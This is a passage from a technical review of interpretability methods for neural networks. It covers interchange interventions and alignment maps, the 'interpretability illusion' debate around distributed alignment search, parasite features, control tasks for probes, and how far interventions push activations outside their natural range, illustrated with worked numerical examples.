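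This is the closest parallel to the theorem about networks. The record of inputs corresponds to input-injectivity, and the correct behaviour corresponds to solving the task. In both cases, the system preserves enough information to determine every state of the algorithm, and the mapping converts that information into those states.

Chalmers's solution is to require more internal structure. In his combinatorial state automaton, each state has several components, and each component must correspond to a separate physical region. The components must also behave correctly in combinations that never arise on their own. A simple record of inputs can't meet these requirements, because the next value of one component usually depends on the others.

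Interchange interventions also create new combinations, yet the theorem holds because of a loophole that Chalmers himself identified. If each component records the previous state of every component, then each one identifies the whole previous state, and a suitable mapping works again. The coordinates of φ have the same property. Chalmers could dismiss such systems as physically impossible, because one with three components would triple in size at each step, growing about 5 × 10⁴⁷-fold in 100 steps. The proof about networks avoids this growth because a single real number can hold unlimited information.

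Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would exclude φ, since each of its coordinates depends on the whole layer. In a network, the requirement would mean aligning each variable with its own group of units. That would also exclude the 20-degree rotation that correctly recovers p and q in the AND network. Chalmers noticed a similar problem with virtual memory, where a computer may move a value from one physical location to another. He left open how far one could relax the requirement without allowing false implementations again.

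He also did not dismiss Putnam's states as "unnatural", because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would settle the matter. He suggested, among other things, requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition instead of a long list of special cases, but he didn't work out the details. A limit on the complexity of alignment maps would similarly rule out a table with a separate entry for every exchange, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

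## Linear alignments that join unrelated directions

Restricting alignment maps to rotations rules out the lookup table that fits every algorithm, but some spurious fits remain. A rotation can place a new axis between two directions that are unrelated when the network runs normally. If one direction tracks the value of the algorithm's variable and the other can change the output, exchanging the coordinate along the new axis may give exactly the answers that the algorithm predicts.

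### A network that copies its input

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this in a network that outputs its input unchanged. Given a number x, the network computes the hidden activations h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, then outputs 2·h2 + h3.

Only h3 carries x to the output. Makelov and colleagues call h1 causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no weight in the output. They call h2 dormant because it is 0 on every input but would change the output if it took another value.

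Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). If an algorithm stores its input in a variable and outputs that variable, it predicts an output of 5 after the variable is exchanged. Exchanging h3 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as predicted.

The direction (1, 1, 0) lies halfway between the axes of h1 and h2. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along (1, 1, 0) is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

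| Exchanged part | State after the exchange | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

For any base x and source x′, the state after the exchange is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. The direction (1, 1, 0) therefore has an IIA of 1, the same as h3. The exchange adds half the difference between the source and base values of h1 to h2, and h2's weight of 2 restores the full difference in the output. Yet exchanging both h1 and h2 completely has no effect on the output, even though the direction lies in the plane they span.

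### The experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they looked for it in GPT-2. In a transformer, each token has a running list of activations, the residual stream, which every component reads and adds to. One kind of component, the MLP layer, expands this list into a longer hidden layer, which it then multiplies by a matrix of output weights. In the smallest GPT-2, the hidden layer has 3,072 activations and the output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer can't affect anything later. Any of these dimensions that vary with the input can serve as h1.

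The task was again indirect object identification, with prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The variable records whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening sentence. Wang and colleagues had traced this information from components in layers 7 and 8 to components in layers 9 to 11, and found that the MLP layers contributed little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden layer of layer 8's MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both on sentences with new names and templates, always exchanging between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. A perfect exchange would make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary". They measured how often the model switched its answer and how much the exchange reduced its preference for the right name. A reduction of 100 per cent removes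 the preference, and anything larger reverses it.

| Exchanged part | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
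| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP resembles (1, 1, 0). It loses most of its effect without the part that can't reach the output, and exchanging the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as a real representation of the names' order. (Some later component reads every direction of the residual stream. For "disconnected" they therefore substituted the directions that three particular components ignore.)

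They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction in its hidden layer, which had an even stronger effect than before.

A second experiment tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Exchanging one learned direction made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed, and exchanging the whole MLP layer did almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues use this to explain why, as Hase and colleagues had found, a small change to one layer's weights can overwrite a fact even if the layer doesn't seem to store it. Such an edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction, so it too may work by activating a dormant pathway.

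### The reply from the inventors of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) deny that these are illusions. The group includes all five inventors of DAS.

Their first premise is that the test for an illusion also classifies good directions as illusions. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the effect remains. For h3, the direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part is disconnected from the output because 2·(−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. An exchange that uses only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies h3 as an illusion even though it is the unit that carries the signal.

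The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the shortened vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its length of 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length 1. The rescaled vector is (0, 0.89, 0.45), the exchange gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so h3 passes the test. Wu and colleagues mention rescaling in a footnote but expect it to make h3 look even worse. The supposed illusion (1, 1, 0) also passes with rescaling, because its connected part lies along the same line. Without rescaling, (1, 1, 0) gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the 1.8 for h3. The objection therefore holds in a different form, since neither version of the test can identify h3 in this network.

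The second premise explains why good directions overlap with disconnected ones. Inputs change a layer's activations along certain directions, and only certain directions affect the next layer. Training doesn't force these two sets to coincide. A direction that follows the variation in the activations will therefore usually have a component that doesn't affect the next layer, which Wu and colleagues regard as an ordinary fact about the geometry of networks.

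Third, they argue that the small network does contain a second copy of x. If we use (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) as axes in place of h1 and h2, the contributions to the output are x, −x and x. The first two cancel on ordinary inputs. Exchanging the first gives x′ − x + x = x′, so the first axis is as good a location for the variable as h3.

Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that their labels depend on the choice of axes in this example. The two candidates even swap roles if we use the perpendicular axes (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The direction (1, −1, 2) is disconnected, because the activations vary along it but this variation doesn't affect the output. The direction (−1, 1, 1) is dormant, because the activations along it are always 0, although changing them would change the output. With these axes, (1, 1, 0) carries the signal and h3 is a mixture of the disconnected and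 dormant directions.

The remaining premises concern the experiments. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 solves the task 91.6 per cent of the time and that their study of Alpaca reached an IIA of about 85 per cent even on unfamiliar prompts. They also distrust the preference-based measure, because an exchange can halve the preference for the right name without changing the answer. This happens, for example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has all the remaining probability.

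One objection to the experiment on facts is that it trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. The matching algorithm only returns the source prompt's answer, so many directions could fit it. A direction fitted to one pair would probably fail on other facts.

### What remains in dispute

The two groups agree on the numbers. Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 and obtained an IIA of about 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. Both groups conclude that the MLP gives the model almost no information about the order of the names. Geiger is an author of both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

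They disagree about whether a partial effect matters. Makelov and colleagues point out that several components often share one signal, so three components that each removed half the preference would together reverse the answer. An analyst who ranked components by this measure might include an MLP layer that normally contributes nothing.

They also disagree about what a cancelling pair is. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported example as interesting hidden structure in the model. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that every MLP layer between two communicating components contains a copy of the message and its exact negative. They add that in GPT-2, unlike in the three-unit network, swapping the roles of the directions would require axes that mix the activations of separate components. The result with random weights supports Makelov and colleagues on this point, because training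 cannot have built a second copy into weights it did not produce.

In both settings the exchange creates states that the network doesn't reach by itself, such as (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states harmless if they don't affect later computation and pernicious if they activate hidden pathways. Whether a state is harmless or pernicious depends partly on what the analyst wants to claim.

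### Gender that controls a verb

In the small network, both candidate locations belong to the same correct algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also support an incorrect algorithm.

A competent English language model continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", because both subjects are singular. An absurd alternative hypothesis is that the subject's gender determines the verb, with masculine subjects taking "is" and feminine ones "are". In a thought experiment, Sutter and colleagues copy the model and add one unit, which is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. Nothing in the model uses this unit, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

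Let g be the activation of the new unit and n the coordinate that the model uses for number, with "are" as the output when n is above 0. Suppose n is −0.5 for both sentences. (The numbers are invented.) An exchange along the direction halfway between g and n has these results:

| Base | Source | g and n after the exchange | Verb | Verb required by the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | 0, 0.5 | are | are |
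| woman | man | 0, −1.5 | is | is |
| man | man | −1, −0.5 | is | is |
| woman | woman | 1, −0.5 | is | are |

Three of the four exchanges pass, although gender does not affect the verb. The last one fails because it exchanges identical states, so the model still outputs "is" after "the woman", as it does without an exchange.

A rotation reads the difference between source and base along one direction and writes it back along the same direction, so it can move n by at most half of the difference in g, which is 1. If n were −3, no rotation would turn "is" into "are".

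A general linear map doesn't have this limit. For example, it can use g and n − 2g as its two coordinates. For the man, g = −1 and n = −3, so the second coordinate is −1. The exchange sets g to 1, the woman's value, and keeps n − 2g at −1, so n rises to 1. The model then outputs "are".

In general, exchanging one coordinate of a linear map changes the base state h(b) to

h′ = h(b) + ( r · (h(s) − h(b)) ) w,

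where h(s) is the source state, r is the direction in which the map reads and w is the direction in which it writes. In a rotation, r and w are the same. In other invertible linear maps they can be almost perpendicular and w can be long, as long as r · w = 1. In the last example r is (1, 0) and w is (1, 2).

### The definition and the conditions

Sutter and colleagues define two kinds of direction in a layer. Activations along a discriminative direction lie above a threshold d for inputs that have some feature and below −d for inputs that lack it. A steering direction controls the output, so the network gives the output that the algorithm prescribes for the value 1 whenever activations along that direction lie above a threshold t, and the output for the value 0 whenever they lie below −t.

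An alignment map can use a discriminative direction to move the activations along a steering direction. If this makes the network appear to implement the algorithm, but the two directions are causally independent in the network, the resulting feature is a parasite feature.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which some invertible linear map passes every interchange intervention for such a combination. Both directions must exist and must not be parallel, and the activations must be well enough separated. Let m be the largest size of any activation along the steering direction, and "gap" the smallest distance between any activation's size along it and t. Let "spread" be the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same group. The condition is

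(m + t) / (2d) < gap / spread.

Let k be the distance that the exchange moves the activations along the steering direction for each unit of difference between the base and source along the discriminative direction. If the base and source are in different groups, they differ by more than 2d, and the exchange must move the state past the opposite threshold, a distance of up to m + t, so k must be at least (m + t)/(2d). If they are in the same group, the exchange must not move the state across a threshold, so k must be below gap/spread. The condition ensures that some k meets both requirements.

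For example, suppose d and t are 1 and the activations along the steering direction have sizes between 2 and 3. Then m is 3, the gap is 1 and k must be at least 2. With a spread of 0.2, k must be below 5, so k = 3 works. With a spread of 1, k would have to be below 1, so this construction would fail.

The proof also needs the network to agree with the algorithm when there is no intervention, a condition that the theorem doesn't list. For exchanges within a group, the proof shows only that the network's output stays the same, so the output matches the algorithm's only if it already did before the exchange. The model in the thought experiment doesn't meet this condition for "the woman".

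Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations. Since a rotation cannot amplify the movement, d must be larger than m + t, which is 4 in the example. The differences within each group must also be small along both directions. (The printed proof subtracts the steering direction from the discriminative one, which moves the output the wrong way, but adding them repairs it.)

The experiments use maps with only slightly more freedom than rotations. Each map rotates the whole layer, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates only. In practice, this second step stretches or shrinks the plane of those coordinates along two perpendicular axes. If it stretches one diagonal of the plane by a factor of 9, for example, the directions in which the map reads and writes are 77 degrees apart.

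### The agreement experiment

Sutter and colleagues first tested the gender hypothesis on Pythia-1B. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. They measured how much the exchange raised the log odds of the predicted verb form against the original one, rather than reporting an IIA, because a sentence can continue in many grammatical ways. They required no change when both subjects had the same gender, which avoids the failure in the last row of the table.

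The map with the extra linear step had a strong effect in many layers. Rotations had a weaker and less consistent one. The same comparison in two other models gave these results in the best layer:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation with a linear step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A value of 2.5 means the odds of the predicted form rise about twelvefold. In GPT-2 Medium, a plain rotation did as well as the more flexible map, so rotations may find parasite features too. For comparison, Sutter and colleagues got a value of 4.3 when they aligned Pythia-1B with a real grammatical rule, that a verb agrees with its subject in being singular or plural.

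Sutter and colleagues found another example in Llama-3.1-8B. The model judged the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". An exchange between a sentence about food and one about entertainment changed the judgement, although the topic should be irrelevant. The odds of the predicted judgement rose about 37-fold on sentences whose nouns and adjectives did not appear in the training data, so testing on new words does not expose this kind of error. Exchanges between two sentences on the same topic also shifted the odds, because they had trained the map to make the judgement assigned to that topic more probable in those exchanges too.

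### The addition experiment

The carry in addition is a more worrying case than gender controlling the number of a verb, because the carry is a plausible variable. Mueller and colleagues had included it in a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods.

The base 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29 has none. If we replace the base's carry with the source's, the answer should fall to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers more than 99 per cent of two-digit additions correctly, but Mueller and colleagues could not find a rotation that aligned the model with the carry. Dalton's search with rotations in another model also failed.

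Sutter and colleagues trained their maps on 34,400 pairs and tested them on 1,000. The maps with the extra linear step could align the carry, most successfully in layer 20. An analyst might have concluded that the model has a carry variable and that rotations are too restrictive to align it.

They then looked for maps of the same kind that would make the carry add or subtract a number other than 10. With 7, for instance, removing the carry from 27 + 64 should give 84. No sensible method of addition does this, yet for every number from 1 to 9 they found a map with an IIA of at least 96.6 per cent. High accuracy for 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a carry, because this class of maps does about as well on variables that the model almost certainly lacks.

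Two further checks support this reading. Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had learned and recorded how the answers changed. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. Moving along the other diagonal raised or lowered the answer by 10. For genuine subject-verb number agreement, by contrast, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

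They also removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent after removing random planes, so the model hardly depends on the plane. This is weaker evidence than the results for other numbers because, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, language models can compensate for missing parts.

None of this shows that Llama-3.1-8B lacks a carry. It may represent one non-linearly, as Sutter and colleagues point out.

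### Directions that are both in normal use

In the three-unit network, h2 is 0 on every input, and h1 affects nothing. A parasite feature doesn't require either condition. The steering direction is active in normal operation because the model uses it whenever it distinguishes "is" from "are". In a real model, the discriminative direction may also be used, for example to choose between "he" and "she". Sutter and colleagues therefore regard the earlier illusion as a special case of theirs.

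This makes parasite features harder to detect. An exchange may put the model in a state that is common on other inputs but never occurs on the inputs in question. A check for unusual activations alone could then miss the problem.

It also weakens the defence that Wu and colleagues gave. They could argue that (1, 1, 0) shows a real second route for x, since x does determine the output. But gender does not determine the verb's number in a competent model, so a map in which it does has the wrong algorithm, regardless of the geometry.

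This verdict assumes that the two directions are causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues admit they use informally. They offer two conditions that should usually be enough. One is that the directions represent unrelated features of the training data, which a competent model should process separately. The other is that moving along the discriminative direction does not affect where the boundary between outputs lies along the steering direction.

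Each condition is open to objection. Calling two features unrelated is a judgement about the data, and a model may still have learned to connect them. This condition is also least useful for plausible hypotheses. For example, a carry and a change of 10 in the answer are plainly related. In a deep network, many later components read both directions, so the directions are likely to interact slightly. The conditions are also not necessary, because a model may process related features separately or contain a mechanism that offsets an interaction between the directions.

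Perpendicular directions are a useful warning sign that an alignment has joined unrelated directions, but they don't prove it. In a ReLU network, we can double a unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output, and this changes the angles between directions.

An analyst could be sure that two directions are independent only by knowing how the network computes its answer, which the alignment was supposed to reveal. Finding that only one map passes would not help, because even a uniquely determined alignment can be parasitic, as Sutter and colleagues note.

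## Tests of the learned map

The alignment to a carry that adds or subtracts 7 was recognizably spurious because nobody thinks Llama adds that way. When the hypothesis is plausible, an analyst needs other evidence to tell whether the alignment is spurious, and some of it comes from testing the learned map itself.

### Untrained networks and arbitrary labels

One control repeats the search on a copy of the network with random weights. This control revealed that RevNets aligned perfectly with untrained Pythia models. It is less useful for detecting a parasite feature, because an untrained model may lack both features that the map joins. The search then fails on the untrained model, which makes the spurious map look sound.

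Another control keeps the trained network but replaces the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for classifiers known as probes. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. "Cat" might always be tagged as a verb, for instance. No grammatical rule produces these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

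Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes perform almost equally well on the real tags. But the largest one does nearly as well on tags that follow no pattern, so it may have reached 97.3 mostly by remembering each word's usual tag.

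The two controls can lead to different conclusions. A linear probe scored 96.6 on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 on an untrained substitute, which would suggest that training had taught the layer almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and only 20.6 on the substitute. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained layer, and so must have used something the layer had learned.

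Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted the control to DAS in *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 tasks, mostly grammatical, built from pairs of sentences that differ in one feature. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". In Pythia models, they copied activations along a single direction from one sentence, the source, into the other and measured how much this raised the log odds of the source's continuation. For the control, they kept the sentences but replaced the two continuations with "dog" and "give". In the gender task, a feminine source should then make the model predict "give" instead of "she".

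In the model with 1 billion parameters, DAS had an average effect of 10.7 and a selectivity of 3.3, while directions from linear probes had an average effect of 3.7 and a selectivity of 4.2. So where DAS worked best on the real tasks, it also shifted the log odds between "dog" and "give" by at least 7.4 on average, which multiplies the odds by more than 1,600. Presumably no model has learned that feminine subjects call for "give". More likely, DAS combined a direction that separates the sentences with one that affects the two words, as in a parasite feature.

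The comparison between DAS and probes is uneven because only DAS trains on the model's output. This lets it adapt its direction to the new words in the control task. A probe learns only which sentences belong together, and the control leaves this unchanged, so the probe yields the same direction for both tasks. Arora and colleagues think that access to the output explains much of DAS's advantage.

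High selectivity is evidence that the map would not have fitted just any labels. It doesn't show that the analyst has named the right variable, because the CausalGym control keeps the sentences in the same groups. If every feminine subject in the data were also a shorter word, gender and word length would have the same selectivity. Low selectivity doesn't show that the variable is wrong either, since a model can have a real gender direction and still be easy to steer towards "dog".

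A control can also test one particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To test this, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Each probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes in the main results beat the control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

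Not everyone accepts the reasoning behind random labels. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works through prompts reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper pointed the opposite way. Hewitt and Liang assume that only the probe can have learned the random tags, but activations that identify a word also determine its random tag, so some representations make the random tags easier to learn than others.

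The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, and low selectivity as inconclusive. Even high selectivity does not show whether the network uses the property.

### Complexity against accuracy

An analyst can also limit the map's complexity directly and plot the best IIA at each level. If one algorithm scores higher than another at every level, the analyst can prefer it without further assumptions. In the first layer of the network for the equality task, the algorithm with both equalities scored higher than the one that stores the object w, with both linear and nonlinear maps.

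The curves will often cross. Suppose one algorithm reaches an IIA of 0.90 with a rotation and 0.91 with a RevNet, while another reaches 0.70 and 0.99. To choose between them, the analyst has to decide how much extra IIA would justify the more complicated map, which no measurement of the network can determine.

Researchers never settled this for probes either, and Hewitt and Liang found support for both simple and complex ones. For parts of speech, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy. On their other task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with two hidden layers scored 92.8 and a bilinear one 91.0, even after they had tuned the probes for selectivity. They infer that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, though the more accurate probe had a selectivity of only 3.0, against 7.9 for the bilinear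 one.

The probes also made different kinds of errors. The larger part-of-speech probe was better at distinguishing nouns from adjectives, but it often labelled a word such as "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it detected separately that the word looked plural and that it was a proper noun, then combined the two itself. If so, the probe's extra power produced a distinction that the representation did not contain.

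A map's complexity depends on how researchers measure it. A rotation of a layer with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent parameters, while a map that bends just one coordinate might need a hundred. The curved map is far simpler by parameter count, but a researcher who equates simplicity with linearity would call the rotation simpler.

The same applies to how one combines the real score with the control score. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses a ratio for its regression tasks instead of a difference:

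probe error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task) / (error on the control task).

The linear probe's error rates on ELMo's first layer were 2.8 per cent on real tags and 28.8 per cent on random ones. On the second layer they were 3.4 and 34.8 per cent. Selectivity, the difference between the two error rates, is 5.4 points higher on the second layer, but one minus their ratio is 0.90 on both. The conclusion about which layer better represents parts of speech therefore depends on the choice of formula, and nobody has derived a formula from that question.

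A complexity limit is most useful for ruling out maps that perform the network's computation themselves, such as the lookup table built for four inputs. It does not rule out simple spurious maps, such as the linear one that made gender control a verb.

### New inputs and unwanted side effects

A map should also work on names and phrasings that were not in its training data, and the RevNets failed on new names. The RAVEL benchmark also requires that exchanging one attribute leave the others unchanged. It tests facts about cities, such as country, continent, language and time zone. If an analyst exchanges the language variable between Paris and Madrid, the model should answer that people in Paris speak Spanish but still place Paris in France. A subspace that carried the city's whole identity would pass a test of language alone but fail RAVEL's, because the exchange would also change the country.

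In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) applied a version of DAS designed for both requirements to Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out data, the IIA for language was only 14.3 per cent. Although training explicitly rewarded separating language from the other attributes, the method did not find a subspace that worked for languages in general.

A learned map can succeed on new inputs even if it relies on a spurious correlation, such as the one between topic and sentiment in Llama. Detecting this requires new data in which the hypothesized variable and the feature the map uses do not vary together.

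### Activations outside the usual range

Grant and colleagues found that exchanges commonly put a network in states it never reaches on its own. They tested three ways of changing language models' activations, including Boundless DAS, and all three moved the activations away from their natural distribution.

Exchanging activations between natural states can easily produce an unnatural one. Suppose a layer has two activations whose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape that exchanges never leave is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, every value of one coordinate occurs with every value of the other, so exchanges are safe only when the exchanged parts vary independently.

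Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and an exchange adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing later changes. But v may still change what individual weights contribute before those contributions cancel, which matters if the claim is about those weights.

Grant and colleagues show a pernicious case in a network with four activations (a, b, c, d) and three ReLU units:

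u1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
u2 = max(0, b − 0.5)
u3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "class A" if the sum of the three is positive, and "class B" otherwise. The experimenter tries to turn B into A by adding the difference between the average states of the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | u1 | u2 | u3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
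| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed, but the first works only through u3, which is 0 on every natural state. Its success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

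A hidden effect may also leave the output unchanged until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add another layer, a class C, and a number that the context supplies. On natural states, the network outputs C only when that number exceeds 1.25. After the first intervention, the threshold drops to 0.75. An analyst who tested only contexts with numbers below 0.75 would miss the effect.

Their remedy is an extra term in the training loss. For each exchange, the analyst finds natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the exchange should produce, and averages their activations to get a target c. If h′ is the state after the exchange, the extra term is

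½‖h′ − c‖² − ½ cos(h′, c),

which is low when h′ is close to c and points the same way. In the Alpaca experiment, a small weight on this term brought the exchanged activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

Grant and colleagues also tried a modified version on artificial activations with ten classes. It applies the penalty to each variable's subspace separately and replaces the usual DAS loss. They measured divergence by the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. The distance fell from 0.032 with the usual loss to 0.007 with the new one, while IIA rose from 0.997 to 0.999. The new loss also did better when they tested the alignments on unfamiliar classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in IIA on those classes. So divergence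 may be a sign of poor generalisation, though the evidence comes from one small artificial task.

In the network that copies its input, with a base of 1 and a source of 5, the target is the natural state (5, 0, 5). Exchanging along the disputed direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), which is 4.9 from the target. Exchanging h3 gives (1, 0, 5), which is 4 from the target. Exchanging along a third candidate, (1, 0, 1), gives exactly (5, 0, 5) and the correct output. The remedy, a penalty on the whole layer, would therefore exclude the dormant route, but it would be lower for (1, 0, 1) than for h3, although half of that direction is the unit h1, which has no effect.

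Requiring only that activations be natural favours copying the entire layer. In the XOR network, even the ordered pair (x, y) passed a test in which the entire layer was copied.

The target may also be unnatural. In the network with classes A and B, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). No input produces this state, and the network doesn't classify it as A. Grant and colleagues stress that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate them.

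### The inputs on which a map works

An IIA of 0.8 could mean that a map fails occasionally on all kinds of input or always on one kind. Li and colleagues distinguish these cases with an interchangeability graph. Each point of the graph is an input that the network answers correctly. A line joins two inputs if exchanging every variable between them, in both directions, gives the results the algorithm predicts. The analyst then looks for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98 per cent of pairs are joined.

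In the first experiment, GPT-2 learned to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where o1, o2 and o3 are comparisons between words in the prompt. DAS found an early location where exchanging the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into two buckets, one where o1 AND o2 was always true and one where it was always false, so the answer was o3.

This suggests that the location holds o3 rather than the answer. A short calculation supports this. If the location holds only o3, an exchange fails when o3 is false in the source and the value of o1 AND o2 differs between the base and the source. If the comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, this happens in ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 19 per cent of pairs, which predicts an IIA of 0.81.

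Li and colleagues then made o1 AND o2 a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated out o1. They conclude that the network computes (o1 AND o2) OR o3 rather than the equivalent (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3). That conclusion would be stronger if searches for the second formula's two variables, o1 OR o3 and o2 OR o3, failed.

The next experiment used Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?". According to the hypothesis, the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to look up the name. Only 24 per cent of input pairs were joined. The good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, and questions about the middle six made up the rest.

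To check that they had not just picked lucky inputs, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to assign unseen inputs to the buckets. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected inputs with an IIA of 90 per cent. Another reached 98 per cent using features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that are rarely active together. The positional account therefore holds within a range that the analyst can state in advance, and the model must use some other mechanism for the middle statements.

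A bucket's high score can also be uninformative. For AND at the idle unit h3 in the XOR network, the graph connects (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) to one another and leaves (1, 1) on its own. The IIA is perfect within the bucket of three because AND is 0 for all three inputs, so no exchange has to change anything.

In the language results for Llama, the dense buckets consisted almost entirely of cities that share a language, such as English or Spanish, and had an IIA of about 98 per cent. Exchanging the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would score just as well. Li and colleagues rightly treat the pattern as a failure of the map, which rarely works between languages. An analyst who reports results for a bucket should also report how much the variable changes inside it.

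### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's causal ladder to match claims with evidence. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. A classifier that predicts refusals from activations establishes an association. Raising the refusal rate by changing those activations establishes the effect of an intervention. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as which change would have made the model refuse a prompt it obeyed.

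Applied to alignment maps, their scheme gives roughly the following requirements:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| These activations contain the variable. | A probe predicts it on held-out inputs, ideally with high selectivity. |
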